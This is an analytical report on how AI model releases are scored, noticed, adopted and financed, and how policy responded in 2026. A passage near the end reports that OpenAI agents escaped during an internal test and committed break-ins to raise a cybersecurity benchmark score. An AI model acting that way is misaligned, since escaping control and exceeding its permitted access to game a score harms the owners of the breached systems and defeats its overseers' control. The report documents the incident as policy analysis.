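*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately on the Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study.

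Choosing the best of many results raises the score even if the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions are tested and chance moves each rating up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. In March 2026, 22 points separated the first and fourth developers on the Arena, so an error of that size could change the order.

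Despite all that testing, Llama 4 was not one of the strongest models. Maverick, the larger of the two versions Meta released in April 2025, scored 133.0 on Epoch's index, almost 12 points below the leader.

Scores can also depend on the software through which a model takes a test. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments that they have to work out. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize Foundation results that Mowshowitz reports. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, which put it ahead of OpenAI's model on the only setup both had used.

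The 100% is still a real result. GPT-6.2 Astra had software that suited it, but it still had to solve every environment, and people also use models this way. For comparing it with Fable 5.2, 70.3% is the fairer number. A headline that compared 100% with 79% would make OpenAI look well ahead, although its model was the same in both of its tests.

### How small steps add up

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Eight months later, the best score on the standard setup was at least 79%. Over the same period, Epoch's trend line for the best models on its general index rose by only 9 or 10 points.

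Scores on a single test can move that quickly because they rise steeply once models approach the test's level of difficulty, but this probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI puzzles, going from 1% to 79% would take a rise of about 29 points on the index. Either the new test has a much steeper slope, or models improved much faster at this kind of task than they did in general, possibly because developers trained for it.

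A long series of modest releases can also add up to a gain comparable to an earlier, more obvious leap. GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points above the previous leader when it came out in August 2025. But Epoch AI found that the length of task a model could complete grew 25-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, compared with 36-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Anyone who followed all ten changes of leader between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have seen most of the 25-fold gain arrive in small steps.

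More than half of the index points that the frontier gained between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 came in small steps after the two large jumps to o1-mini and o1. Most of those small steps depended on the new method, long reasoning. Epoch's trend for models without long reasoning, extended to June 2026, reaches about 144, compared with Fable 5's 162.5. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because developers stopped trying to advance the older kind of model. But it suggests that refinement achieved so much partly because developers had first found a new method to refine.

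Developers refined the method largely by letting models work for longer. In 2025, members of OpenAI's mathematics team said this had helped their model win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says that the time models could usefully spend on a problem had grown from about six seconds to about 100 minutes in a year. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck later gave a figure of days or even a week in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*.

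On long tasks, a gradual improvement in accuracy can lead to a sudden success. If a proof needs 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the proof in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% it will succeed in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. A model that can find and correct its own mistakes does better still. The difference between 95% and 99% is hard to notice on a single step, but it could determine whether a model solves a famous open problem.

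AI solved several such problems in 2026. In July, Terence Tao examined a result found with Anthropic's Fable that disproved a long-standing conjecture in algebra for three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, he thought it very unlikely that the result had been found simply by trying possibilities. In October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reviewed the proof for OpenAI in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* and said that it had not properly credited the earlier human work it depended on.

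Several years of steady improvement could explain these results without another new method as important as reasoning, since GPT-6 Astra scored close to the existing trend in September. But developers keep many training methods secret and used unreleased models for some of this work, so an undisclosed breakthrough is also possible.

A new method, a higher score and a larger effect on the world can each occur without the others. Google's first reasoning model in Epoch's data used a new method but scored only a point higher than Google's ordinary model. GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 percentage points on ARC-AGI-3 from a different setup. DeepSeek-R1 had its greatest effect through its low cost, although OpenAI already had both the method and a higher score.

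## How much public attention do new models get, and how long does it last?

Most new models get a burst of attention that fades within days or weeks, and some get hardly any. The size of the burst has little to do with how much better the model is. DeepSeek-R1 was not the strongest model when it came out in January 2025, but it set off the largest burst in a count of posts on the social network Bluesky up to August 2026. It is harder to tell whether people are growing tired of new models, partly because most of the data come from people who already follow AI.

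### Ways to measure attention

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Web searches | How often people look up a term | People who open an app directly or ask a chatbot |
| News volume | Articles that mention a model | Whether anybody read them |
| Page views | Visits to a page, such as a Wikipedia article | People who already know what the model is |
| Social media posts | What people choose to write | People who read but don't post |
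| Surveys | What a sample of the public has heard of or used | Bursts that come and go between surveys |

Search data is easy to misread. Google Trends, the usual source, scores a term's popularity from 0 to 100, where 100 is its peak in the chosen period. If a later peak is twice as high, the earlier peak's score drops from 100 to 50, even though the earlier searches haven't changed. People's reasons for searching can also change. Someone who typed "ChatGPT" in December 2022 probably wanted to find out what it was, but today the same person may only want to reach the website.

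News counts have a similar problem, since one agency story reprinted by 200 newspapers can count as 200 articles. Surveys are the best guide to the general public, but one that runs every six months would probably miss a two-week burst of attention. The most detailed studies use posts, which researchers can match to a release because they have exact times.

### From ChatGPT to GPT-6 Astra

Three counts of posts cover most of the period since ChatGPT's launch. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is based on 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) is based on 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI products from October 2022 to December 2025. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez,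 2026) tracks mentions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek on Bluesky from January 2025 to August 2026.

| Release | Date | Reddit | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | The ChatGPT forum opened the next day | Before the count |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Posts about OpenAI grew more negative over the next 14 months | Before the count |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Posts about it rose 19-fold | Highest peak of any model family |
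| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | About five times the usual number of posts in the ChatGPT forum | Highest peak for ChatGPT |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | After the counts | After the count |

No single count covers all five releases, so we can't rank them by attention. The ChatGPT forum also has no baseline from before ChatGPT's launch.

Whether DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5 drew more attention depends on the measure. DeepSeek had the higher peak on Bluesky. On Reddit, posts about DeepSeek grew more in relative terms, but only from 119 to 2,253. When GPT-5 came out, the ChatGPT forum had 4,898 posts between 7 and 14 August 2025, about 3,900 more than usual. The Reddit studies filtered posts differently, so this comparison is rough. But it makes sense that GPT-5 mattered more in a forum for people who already used ChatGPT, while DeepSeek was news to a wider audience.

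On Bluesky, posts about four of the five model families jumped after particular events, not all of them releases, and then fell back. Posts about Grok rose sharply when Grok 4 came out and again during a scandal over child sexual abuse material. Posts about Claude, however, increased in early 2026, before either of the Claude events that Huynh and colleagues marked, and stayed at the higher level. A backlash over Claude's military use then added a short spike, as did the release of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast at the time, so the steady rise may reflect more people using Claude.

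### How attention to DeepSeek-R1 spread

The wider public took a week to notice DeepSeek-R1. After the release on 20 January, discussion on Bluesky rose slightly among people who worked with AI or computers and stayed flat in most other groups. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store. That day, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about $590 billion in market value. In almost every group with enough data, discussion peaked about a day and a half later and had died down by the beginning of March.

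DeepSeek had published the model and its test results a week earlier, so the delay suggests that most people were reacting to the popular app and the fall in share prices. But these causes are hard to separate from the attention itself, because downloads of the app were a sign of attention, and some investors may have sold because so many people were suddenly talking about DeepSeek.

Huynh and colleagues studied the spread with a model borrowed from epidemiology. Each user has not yet posted about DeepSeek, is currently posting about it, or has stopped. The rate at which users in the first group start posting is

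β × (number of accounts they follow that are now discussing DeepSeek) + μ.

The first term represents spread from one user to another, and μ is the direct response to outside news. To estimate μ on 27 January, Huynh and colleagues looked only at users who didn't follow anyone in their group who was discussing DeepSeek at the time. They also calculated a reproduction number, like the one used for diseases. A topic can grow as users pick it up from each other if this number is above 1, but below 1 it dies out unless more news arrives.

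| Group | Share who posted about DeepSeek | Direct response compared with normal | Reproduction number at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| General interest in AI | 21.1% | 52 times | 1.43 |
| Supporters of AI | 19.8% | 112 times | 1.81 |
| Opponents of AI | 16.0% | 110 times | 1.08 |
| AI researchers | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer scientists | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economists | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
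| Geneticists and biotechnologists | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

Supporters and opponents of AI responded to the news almost equally strongly, but supporters passed the topic on more, so their discussion peaked higher and more than a day later. Economists responded very strongly to the news directly, perhaps because of the stock market, but the topic barely spread among them.

The direct responses are not fully comparable across groups. AI researchers' figure may be low because they were already discussing DeepSeek in early January, which would raise their baseline. Users who followed no active member of their own group may also have seen posts from people outside it, so some of the response counted as direct probably spread from other users.

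The share of people who posted is easier to interpret. Even in the most interested group, four in five people never mentioned DeepSeek in two months. Among marine biologists, about four out of 1,049 (0.4%) mentioned it. Many others must have read about it, but a small minority can produce a burst of posts that looks enormous on a chart, and one AI researcher posted about DeepSeek 137 times.

### Attention without enthusiasm

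A surge in posts doesn't mean that people are pleased. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used an AI model to classify Reddit posts as positive, negative or neutral, and checked a sample against human judgements. They then compared posts about a developer's models before and after each release. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
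| Gemini 2.5 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the 19-fold rise in posts and the worst change in tone. Many people wanted to try it but ran into errors and downtime, and others complained that it refused to discuss sensitive political topics. They still admired its ability and low price. The exact change in tone is uncertain because there were only 119 earlier posts, so chance could shift the result by about 9 points.

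Although GPT-5 had just taken first place on Epoch AI's index by 2.5 points, the reaction to it was mostly about the loss of GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed when it released the new model. Many people were used to GPT-4o. Some users said their writing or programming had suffered, while others felt they had lost a companion.

Dai and colleagues found that 27% of posts in the ChatGPT forum during the week of the release were about frustration with a version of the product, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30% of those complaints involved emotional support or companionship. OpenAI's research found that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. People who are upset are more likely to post, so the number of posts is a better measure of how strongly some users felt than of how many were affected.

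The mood improved after GPT-5.1 came out in November. Rahimzadeh and colleagues saw little new excitement and attribute the improvement mainly to fewer complaints about GPT-5.

None of this measures public opinion. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and those who join an AI forum are probably more technical and quicker to adopt new products than most people. AI may also have written some of the posts.

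### ChatGPT becomes an ordinary product

Over three years, members of the ChatGPT forum came to treat ChatGPT less as a marvel and more as an everyday tool. In January 2023, 61% of requests for help asked how to use ChatGPT or wanted guidance. By November 2025 that fell to 26%, while complaints that it was not working as expected grew from 17% to 32%. Members also speculated less about how AI worked and what it would do in future.

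Dai and colleagues point out that people post about what seems noteworthy, often because it is new or upsetting. Somebody who was amazed in 2023 that ChatGPT could write a computer program may use it for that every day in 2025 and never post about it. Posts can therefore decline while use rises, and the number of ChatGPT users was still growing. Some discussions may also have moved to more specialised forums.

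Artists and designers show a similar pattern. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, analysed 122,506 Reddit conversations from 80 creative forums between April 2022 and February 2025. Most discussion about understanding AI dealt with practical questions, such as how to get a good result from a tool. Discussion of what AI can do and whether using it is ethical surged only around prominent events.

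Some effects of a product can attract more attention even as the product itself becomes familiar. Posts about therapy and emotional attachment in the ChatGPT forum began to increase in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out, and were still increasing a year and a half later. Privacy worries also grew as people shared more personal information.

### Do frequent small releases dull excitement?

The idea that people pay less attention to new models when releases are frequent comes from the psychology of habituation. People and animals respond less and less to a harmless event that keeps happening, as when someone stops noticing a ticking clock. The response usually fades faster if the event is weak and frequent. It recovers after a break, and an unfamiliar event can revive it. If people react to AI models in the same way, a run of small releases should attract less and less attention until there is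 a long gap or something surprising happens.

A related theory concerns public problems. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

- Experts know about a problem, but the public does not.
- The public discovers it with alarm and is confident of a solution.
- People realise how much a solution would cost.
- Interest declines.
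- The problem gets only occasional attention, though more than before the cycle began.

The burst of interest in DeepSeek only partly fits this cycle. Specialists noticed the model first, the public followed, and interest then collapsed, as the theory predicts. But people lost interest because they had heard the news, not because they had discovered the cost of solving a problem. The theory also fits ChatGPT and Claude poorly, which people keep discussing because they use them.

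The evidence is mixed on whether people lose interest as releases become more frequent. Anthropic was releasing major models about three times as often by mid-2026 as it had before, yet the number of posts about Claude settled at a higher level and jumped again when Fable 5 came out. The positive share of Reddit posts about Anthropic also rose, from about 20% in late 2023 to 35% in late 2025. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. If frequent releases always dulled excitement, posts about Anthropic should have become more negative too.

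A long break between releases did not preserve enthusiasm either. OpenAI released no major new flagship for 14 months after GPT-4, and the share of negative posts grew throughout that period. GPT-4o then attracted intense attention. Habituation would predict this after a gap, but OpenAI had also demonstrated that the model could hold a natural spoken conversation, which would have drawn attention even without one.

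DeepSeek is the best evidence that people get used to new models. Its V4 models came out in the spring of 2026 and spread rapidly among software developers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — June 2026* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of the text passing through Vercel's service for developers rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May. But V4 drew nothing close to the burst of attention that R1 had on Bluesky, because a cheap, capable Chinese model was no longer a surprise.

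The average attention per release may fall because more models are coming out, even if people are as interested as before. Suppose people write 10,000 posts a month about new models. If the number of monthly releases rises from two to ten, the average falls from 5,000 posts per release to 1,000, although total interest hasn't changed. To distinguish this crowding from habituation, researchers would need to track the total as well as the average, compare similar releases after short and long gaps, and allow for growth in the number of users. None of the three counts of posts does this.

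### What people notice instead of index points

Attention seems to depend more on what a release changes for people than on its score. Gemini 3 Pro raised the best score on Epoch AI's index by 2.8 points, slightly more than GPT-5 did, but caused only a modest, brief rise in posts on Bluesky. GPT-5 replaced a model used in ChatGPT, a much-discussed product, and caused the largest spike in posts about ChatGPT.

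New abilities can have a lasting effect even when the score barely moves. When GPT-4o came out in the spring of 2024, each new leader was adding only about a point to the index, but many people became emotionally attached to GPT-4o. The complaints at its launch were also about abilities people wanted to use. The share of posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19 percentage points, mainly because OpenAI had demonstrated voice and video features that most users could not yet try.

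DeepSeek-R1 was cheap, came from a little-known company and could reason at length, and its app was free to download. Price and surprise probably explain much of the reaction to it, but one case isn't enough to determine which of these features mattered most.

A better test would compare many releases that differ in only one of these respects. For now, the index is a poor predictor of attention, because a model can gain two points by doing better on difficult programming tasks that few members of the public will attempt.

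### Model fatigue among professional buyers

People who choose AI models for a living can't ignore new releases as easily as the public can. After the four launches in the first week of September 2026, Zhen Lu, who runs the AI start-up Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem. IT之家 reported that executives and IT managers were spending a lot of time and money comparing products.

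Suresh Vasudevan, the head of another start-up, Clockwork Systems, said a company that wanted to compare ten models for a task might test only five because the computing power for tests is expensive. But he did not think the releases were trivial. In his view, every new model was now so strong that people struggled to recognise a real leap and could see the change only by looking back at where they had started.

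Fatigued buyers still change models quickly. Vercel, which hosts websites and software, runs a gateway that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*, reports Vercel's finding that a model has a "half-life" of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. If traffic to a model halves every six weeks, about 5% of it remains after six months.

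Use of a new model can grow quickly after launch. Four days after Claude Fable 5 came out, customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026). Daily traffic to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, grew about 50-fold in the two weeks after its release. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that a model from TypeSafe AI, a newcomer, reached more than twice the share of teams on its first day that any other recent launch had.

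Rapid growth in traffic makes existing customers appear to switch models more than they do. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that 81% of traffic on its gateway in July 2026 went to models that had not been available there six months earlier. But total traffic had grown by 29% in June alone. At that rate, it would be 4.6 times as large after six months. If every existing customer kept the same models and all the additional traffic went to new ones, the new models would have 78% of the total.

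Customer retention is better evidence that people leave. Tunguz estimates in *The AI Colander* that AI models still have between just under 10% and about 40% of their customers in the fifth month, compared with about 90% for ordinary business software. These figures don't measure loyalty to the developer, because a customer who leaves one model may move to a newer one from the same company. Vercel's customers are also likely to switch more than most, because a gateway makes switching easy.

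Much of this switching is to models other than the most capable one. Among the most popular models on OpenRouter, a similar gateway, only about 15% to 18% of traffic between November 2025 and May 2026 went to models that scored within 10% of the best one available, and the share fell slightly over the period (Tunguz, *Model Release Exhaustion*). Price seems to matter a great deal. Open-weight models, which are usually cheaper, handled 56% of Vercel's traffic in August, when the average price of a given amount of text fell by 23% (Kitson 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*).

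Traffic is also a weaker measure of human interest than it once was. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) estimates that 79% of the platform's traffic in November came from agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task. In October, their average request was about 24 times as long as a person's. A company that changes the model behind one busy agent can therefore move more traffic than thousands of people trying a new chatbot.

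By late November, open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's traffic, but closed models still received nearly three quarters of the spending. On Vercel's gateway in June, Anthropic received 61% of spending for 32% of the traffic, and its share of spending was even higher for work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as programming. Many buyers evidently use cheap models for large volumes of routine work and still pay for a leading model when they think it is worth the price.

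## Does public attention speed up the race or help society adapt?

Public attention probably speeds up the race, because it helps developers raise money for their next models. Estimates of how much ChatGPT, the best-known case, sped up progress range from one week to sixteen. Attention also helps society adapt, but governments have so far reacted more to alarming incidents than to the steady improvement of models.

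### How a popular model pays for the next one

A release that people talk about brings in users, and some of them pay. Growing revenue attracts more investment. The developer spends this money on computing power and staff to train the next model. If that model is popular too, the cycle repeats.

Anthropic went through this cycle very quickly in 2026. Axios reports that its coding tool went viral, and Fortune (2026) reports that its annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May. Nusca (2026), in *What Anthropic’s IPO prospectus reveals*, gives second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, about two and a half times the first quarter's, and computing costs of $5.6 billion.

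On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The shares rose that day even though US share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

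The sale would pay for about three and a half years of computing at the second-quarter rate. But *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buying $637 billion worth, enough for about 28 years at that rate. The company owes minimum payments for years whether or not it needs the capacity, while many of its customers pay only for what they use, so it has to keep producing models that people want to buy.

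Anthropic told investors that it earns $2.08 for every dollar it spends on computing. The ratio doesn't show what another dollar of computing would bring in, because some of the computing probably went into models that were not yet on sale, and the revenue came from models trained earlier. The ratio also leaves out salaries and other costs, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year.

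Success probably helps with hiring too. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, and publicly traded shares give it another way to reward them. But there is little evidence on how many researchers choose a laboratory because of a celebrated release.

Some of Anthropic's revenue may come from people copying its models through distillation. Customers who broke its rules provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Fried reports that some outside experts suspect much of this came from distillation. If so, these customers were helping to fund Anthropic's next model while helping its rivals catch up.

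### Does the total grow?

This cycle speeds up AI as a whole only if the total money going into it grows. When Google's Gemini models won over users and investors in late 2025, OpenAI lost part of what Google gained. By spring 2026, OpenAI had missed its own targets for users and revenue. Axios reported that its finance chief had privately questioned whether it could pay for future computing if revenue didn't grow faster.

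Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times as much as in 2024. Much of this pays for the data centres and chips that AI developers use.

Attention is only one cause of this growth. Businesses buy AI because it is useful, and investment would probably have risen even if no launch had drawn much attention. Companies also can't always get computing power immediately, even when they have the money. Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

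Investors can also become alarmed. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion in value. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) attributes the fall partly to worries about AI spending and partly to a weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Four of the five biggest spenders had spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses generated.

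Attention to one developer's success can make it harder for a rival to raise money. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that the Nasdaq 100 fell by about 3% after the release of DeepSeek-R1 and again after that of Kimi K3, a later Chinese model. Other important news came out both times, so the models may not have caused the whole fall. After Kimi K3, competing laboratories with no other strong business lost the most.

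### How far did ChatGPT hasten AI?

ChatGPT is a good test case because it attracted enormous attention without a comparable leap in ability. OpenAI had been improving its models since GPT-3 in 2020, but most people didn't notice until they could talk to one for free.

Paul Christiano led early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI used this method to train ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defended the work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI by making models more useful and profitable. His rough guess was that his own involvement had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

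A critic replied that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed most of this effect to RLHF. Christiano thought a convenient chatbot trained on good examples of conversation would have had much the same effect.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released a few weeks later, seemed to be a test. It behaved badly, and the critic suspected that Microsoft had built it without RLHF. Another reader thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, because older models without RLHF did not have the same faults.

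Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing when they compared the $10 billion with total AI investment. The critic put that total at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so ChatGPT would have added 2% to 5%. Christiano agreed this was plausible and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, mainly because they thought the extra money would go more directly into building AGI than most AI spending does.

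These estimates depend heavily on the total. Another reader thought the large technology companies could not usefully spend that much so soon, and guessed they would invest about $50 billion between them. An extra $10 billion would increase that by 20%.

Christiano's best argument is that people would probably have discovered what AI could do by the time GPT-4 came out, 104 days after ChatGPT. If the same investment would otherwise have arrived 104 days later, ChatGPT can't have brought AGI forward by more than about 15 weeks. The critic's highest estimate is slightly above that limit, and even an estimate close to the limit would mean that nearly all later progress depended on the investment.

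The limit isn't certain, because GPT-4 might have attracted much less notice if ChatGPT hadn't already been popular. ChatGPT also did better than either side had expected. When UBS analysts estimated that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, the critic raised the estimate of its impact by half.

Christiano and the critic were making informed guesses, and later investment doesn't show which of them was right. Spending has grown enormously since 2023, but the same growth might have come a few months later without ChatGPT.

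### Do searches predict patents?

If public interest drives invention, a rise in searches about AI might be followed by a rise in AI patents. Rafe and Das (2026) tested this in *Coupled-NeuralHP* with American data from 2014 to 2023. They combined Google searches for 20 terms with counts of patent documents in eight fields of AI. They fitted their models to data through 2022, then predicted the patent counts for 2023.

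Adding search interest made the predictions worse. The typical error in the predicted counts rose from 471 to 488 in their main model and from 532 to 673 in a simpler one. Rafe and Das also looked for a sudden change in the relationship between searches and patents during 2022. November, when ChatGPT launched, ranked 11th out of 12, while February, which they had included only for comparison, ranked first.

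Rafe and Das's patent study is a weak test of whether attention speeds up the AI race, mainly because they counted documents by publication date, and American applications normally stay secret for 18 months. Most of the documents published in 2023 therefore describe inventions from before ChatGPT, so its popularity can't have inspired them.

The method may also miss links that exist. When Rafe and Das tested it on artificial data with known answers, it scored 0.73 out of 1 at finding effects of inventions on searches, but only 0.40 at finding effects of searches on inventions.

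Patents are a poor measure of frontier AI because developers keep many of their training methods secret. A better test would compare public attention with later spending on computing power and research staff, using data from after 2023.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that releasing AI in stages would give people, governments and other institutions time to understand it, experience its benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and introduce rules. Because expert predictions about AI have usually been wrong, OpenAI preferred to release weaker systems and learn from them. Early mistakes should also do less harm than later ones.

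Christiano argued that if developers avoid making their models useful, people will underestimate AI for longer, and change will be faster and more abrupt when they realize what it can do. Low spending now may also allow a larger jump later. If training the best model costs $1 billion when a powerful new method appears, developers may quickly increase that tenfold, but they have less room for a sudden increase if training already costs $10 billion.

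Suppose a developer's best model improves by one point a month. After gaining six points it will cause minor accidents that alert people to the risks, and after twelve it will be dangerous. With monthly releases, people get six months' warning. If the developer releases nothing for a year, people get no warning, because the next model it releases is already dangerous.

Now suppose that monthly releases bring in enough money to double the rate of progress. People still get three months' warning, but the danger arrives after six months instead of twelve. Three months may be enough to repair faulty software, but probably not to pass a law. Safety researchers who could have used the full year have only six months.

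OpenAI recognised this problem. It said it would significantly change its approach of releasing models often if the drawbacks, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. It also thought a slower transition would be safer and that the leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased their computing power.

People also disagree about what counts as gradual release. In 2019 OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 and temporarily withheld the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI now describes that decision as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, replies that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already gradual, and was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

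### Where gradual release can fail

Small changes, such as the two-point steps between leading models, can go unnoticed. A legislature that ignored the last ten releases has no obvious reason to act on the eleventh, even if the eleven together have changed what AI can do.

A developer's rivals may also determine when it releases a model. OpenAI apparently brought GPT-5.2 forward, although the public had not become any readier for it. OpenAI's argument assumes that a developer leaves enough time between versions to learn from each one. The 18 days between major releases from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were long enough to find some technical faults, but not to learn how a model affects schools or jobs.

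The most serious objection is that frequent releases may bring in the money that speeds up the race. A developer could reduce this effect by showing new models to auditors and officials before selling them. But far fewer people would then learn from using the models, and the developer would have less revenue for both safety research and stronger models.

Critics of gradual release also have to consider that developers keep using their unreleased models for research. Keeping a model off the market gives society more time only if it also slows that research.

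### Who joined the debate about ChatGPT?

The launch of ChatGPT started a broad public discussion. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million people in 117 countries wrote in the first two months. It treats the launch as a focusing event, one that suddenly makes many people think about the same issue. Earlier image generators had caused less discussion, probably in part because more people write for a living than make pictures.

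Rauchfleisch and colleagues used people's profiles to identify their jobs and the skills those jobs require. People in jobs that rely on programming or mathematics tended to join the discussion early and to be more positive. People whose work depends on writing joined later and were more sceptical, perhaps because they had more to lose.

The discussion became more critical over time, mostly because sceptics joined it and not because early users generally changed their minds. Suppose 100 people start a discussion and 70% of them are positive. If 300 more join and 40% of the newcomers are positive, the positive share falls to 47.5% without anyone changing their opinion.

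This partly supports OpenAI's case. The launch brought people whom AI might harm into the public discussion, and a society deciding how to use AI needs to hear from them. But the case also depends on people learning from experience, and there was little sign of that on Twitter. Two months may have been too short for people to learn much, and Twitter users are not typical of the public.

The American public became more worried. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was still 50% in 2025, although models had become far more capable. People seem to have reacted more to the arrival of chatbots than to later improvements, though the question doesn't measure how strongly they feel.

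### What changed after Mythos and the escaped agents?

Two disclosures in 2026 seem to have influenced American policy more than any ordinary release had. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and committed break-ins while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

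According to Axios, the Mythos disclosure jolted the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, which no administration had done before. After the July incident, Altman said developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against some of the new abilities. The employees' petition and the White House accord followed within ten weeks.

Steady progress had not produced a comparable response. The best public score on Epoch's index rose by about 32 points between GPT-4 and the Mythos announcement. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, even though the models were much stronger by then.

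Still, the incidents were partly a result of steady progress. A model can improve gradually at programming, and most people see no reason for concern until it can break into real systems. Officials may have been reacting sensibly to a new danger, rather than to one they had previously overlooked.

Even the shock of the Mythos disclosure didn't produce rules quickly. Eight weeks later, on 2 June, Trump had still not issued an expected executive order that could have required developers to share new models with the government before release, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The government intervened abruptly against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that summer, but the September accord was voluntary.

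Past public enthusiasm for AI brought in investors, and their holdings may now make governments more reluctant to slow it down. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market's value is now tied to expectations about AI, and that those shares account for a third of American wealth. A law that slowed AI could therefore reduce many voters' savings.

Neither incident clearly supports gradual release. Anthropic warned people about Mythos two months before it sold a model of that class to the public, so a developer can draw attention to a danger without releasing the model. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so a different schedule of public releases would not have prevented the escape.

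OpenAI no longer relies on small steps alone. Its paper *Built for broad benefit* proposes an organisation that could help the world coordinate, including by "slowing frontier development when needed", so that society's defences can keep up. But OpenAI expects AI to be doing a significant share of its own research by March 2028, which could leave society with less time between models.

### Is society keeping up with the models?

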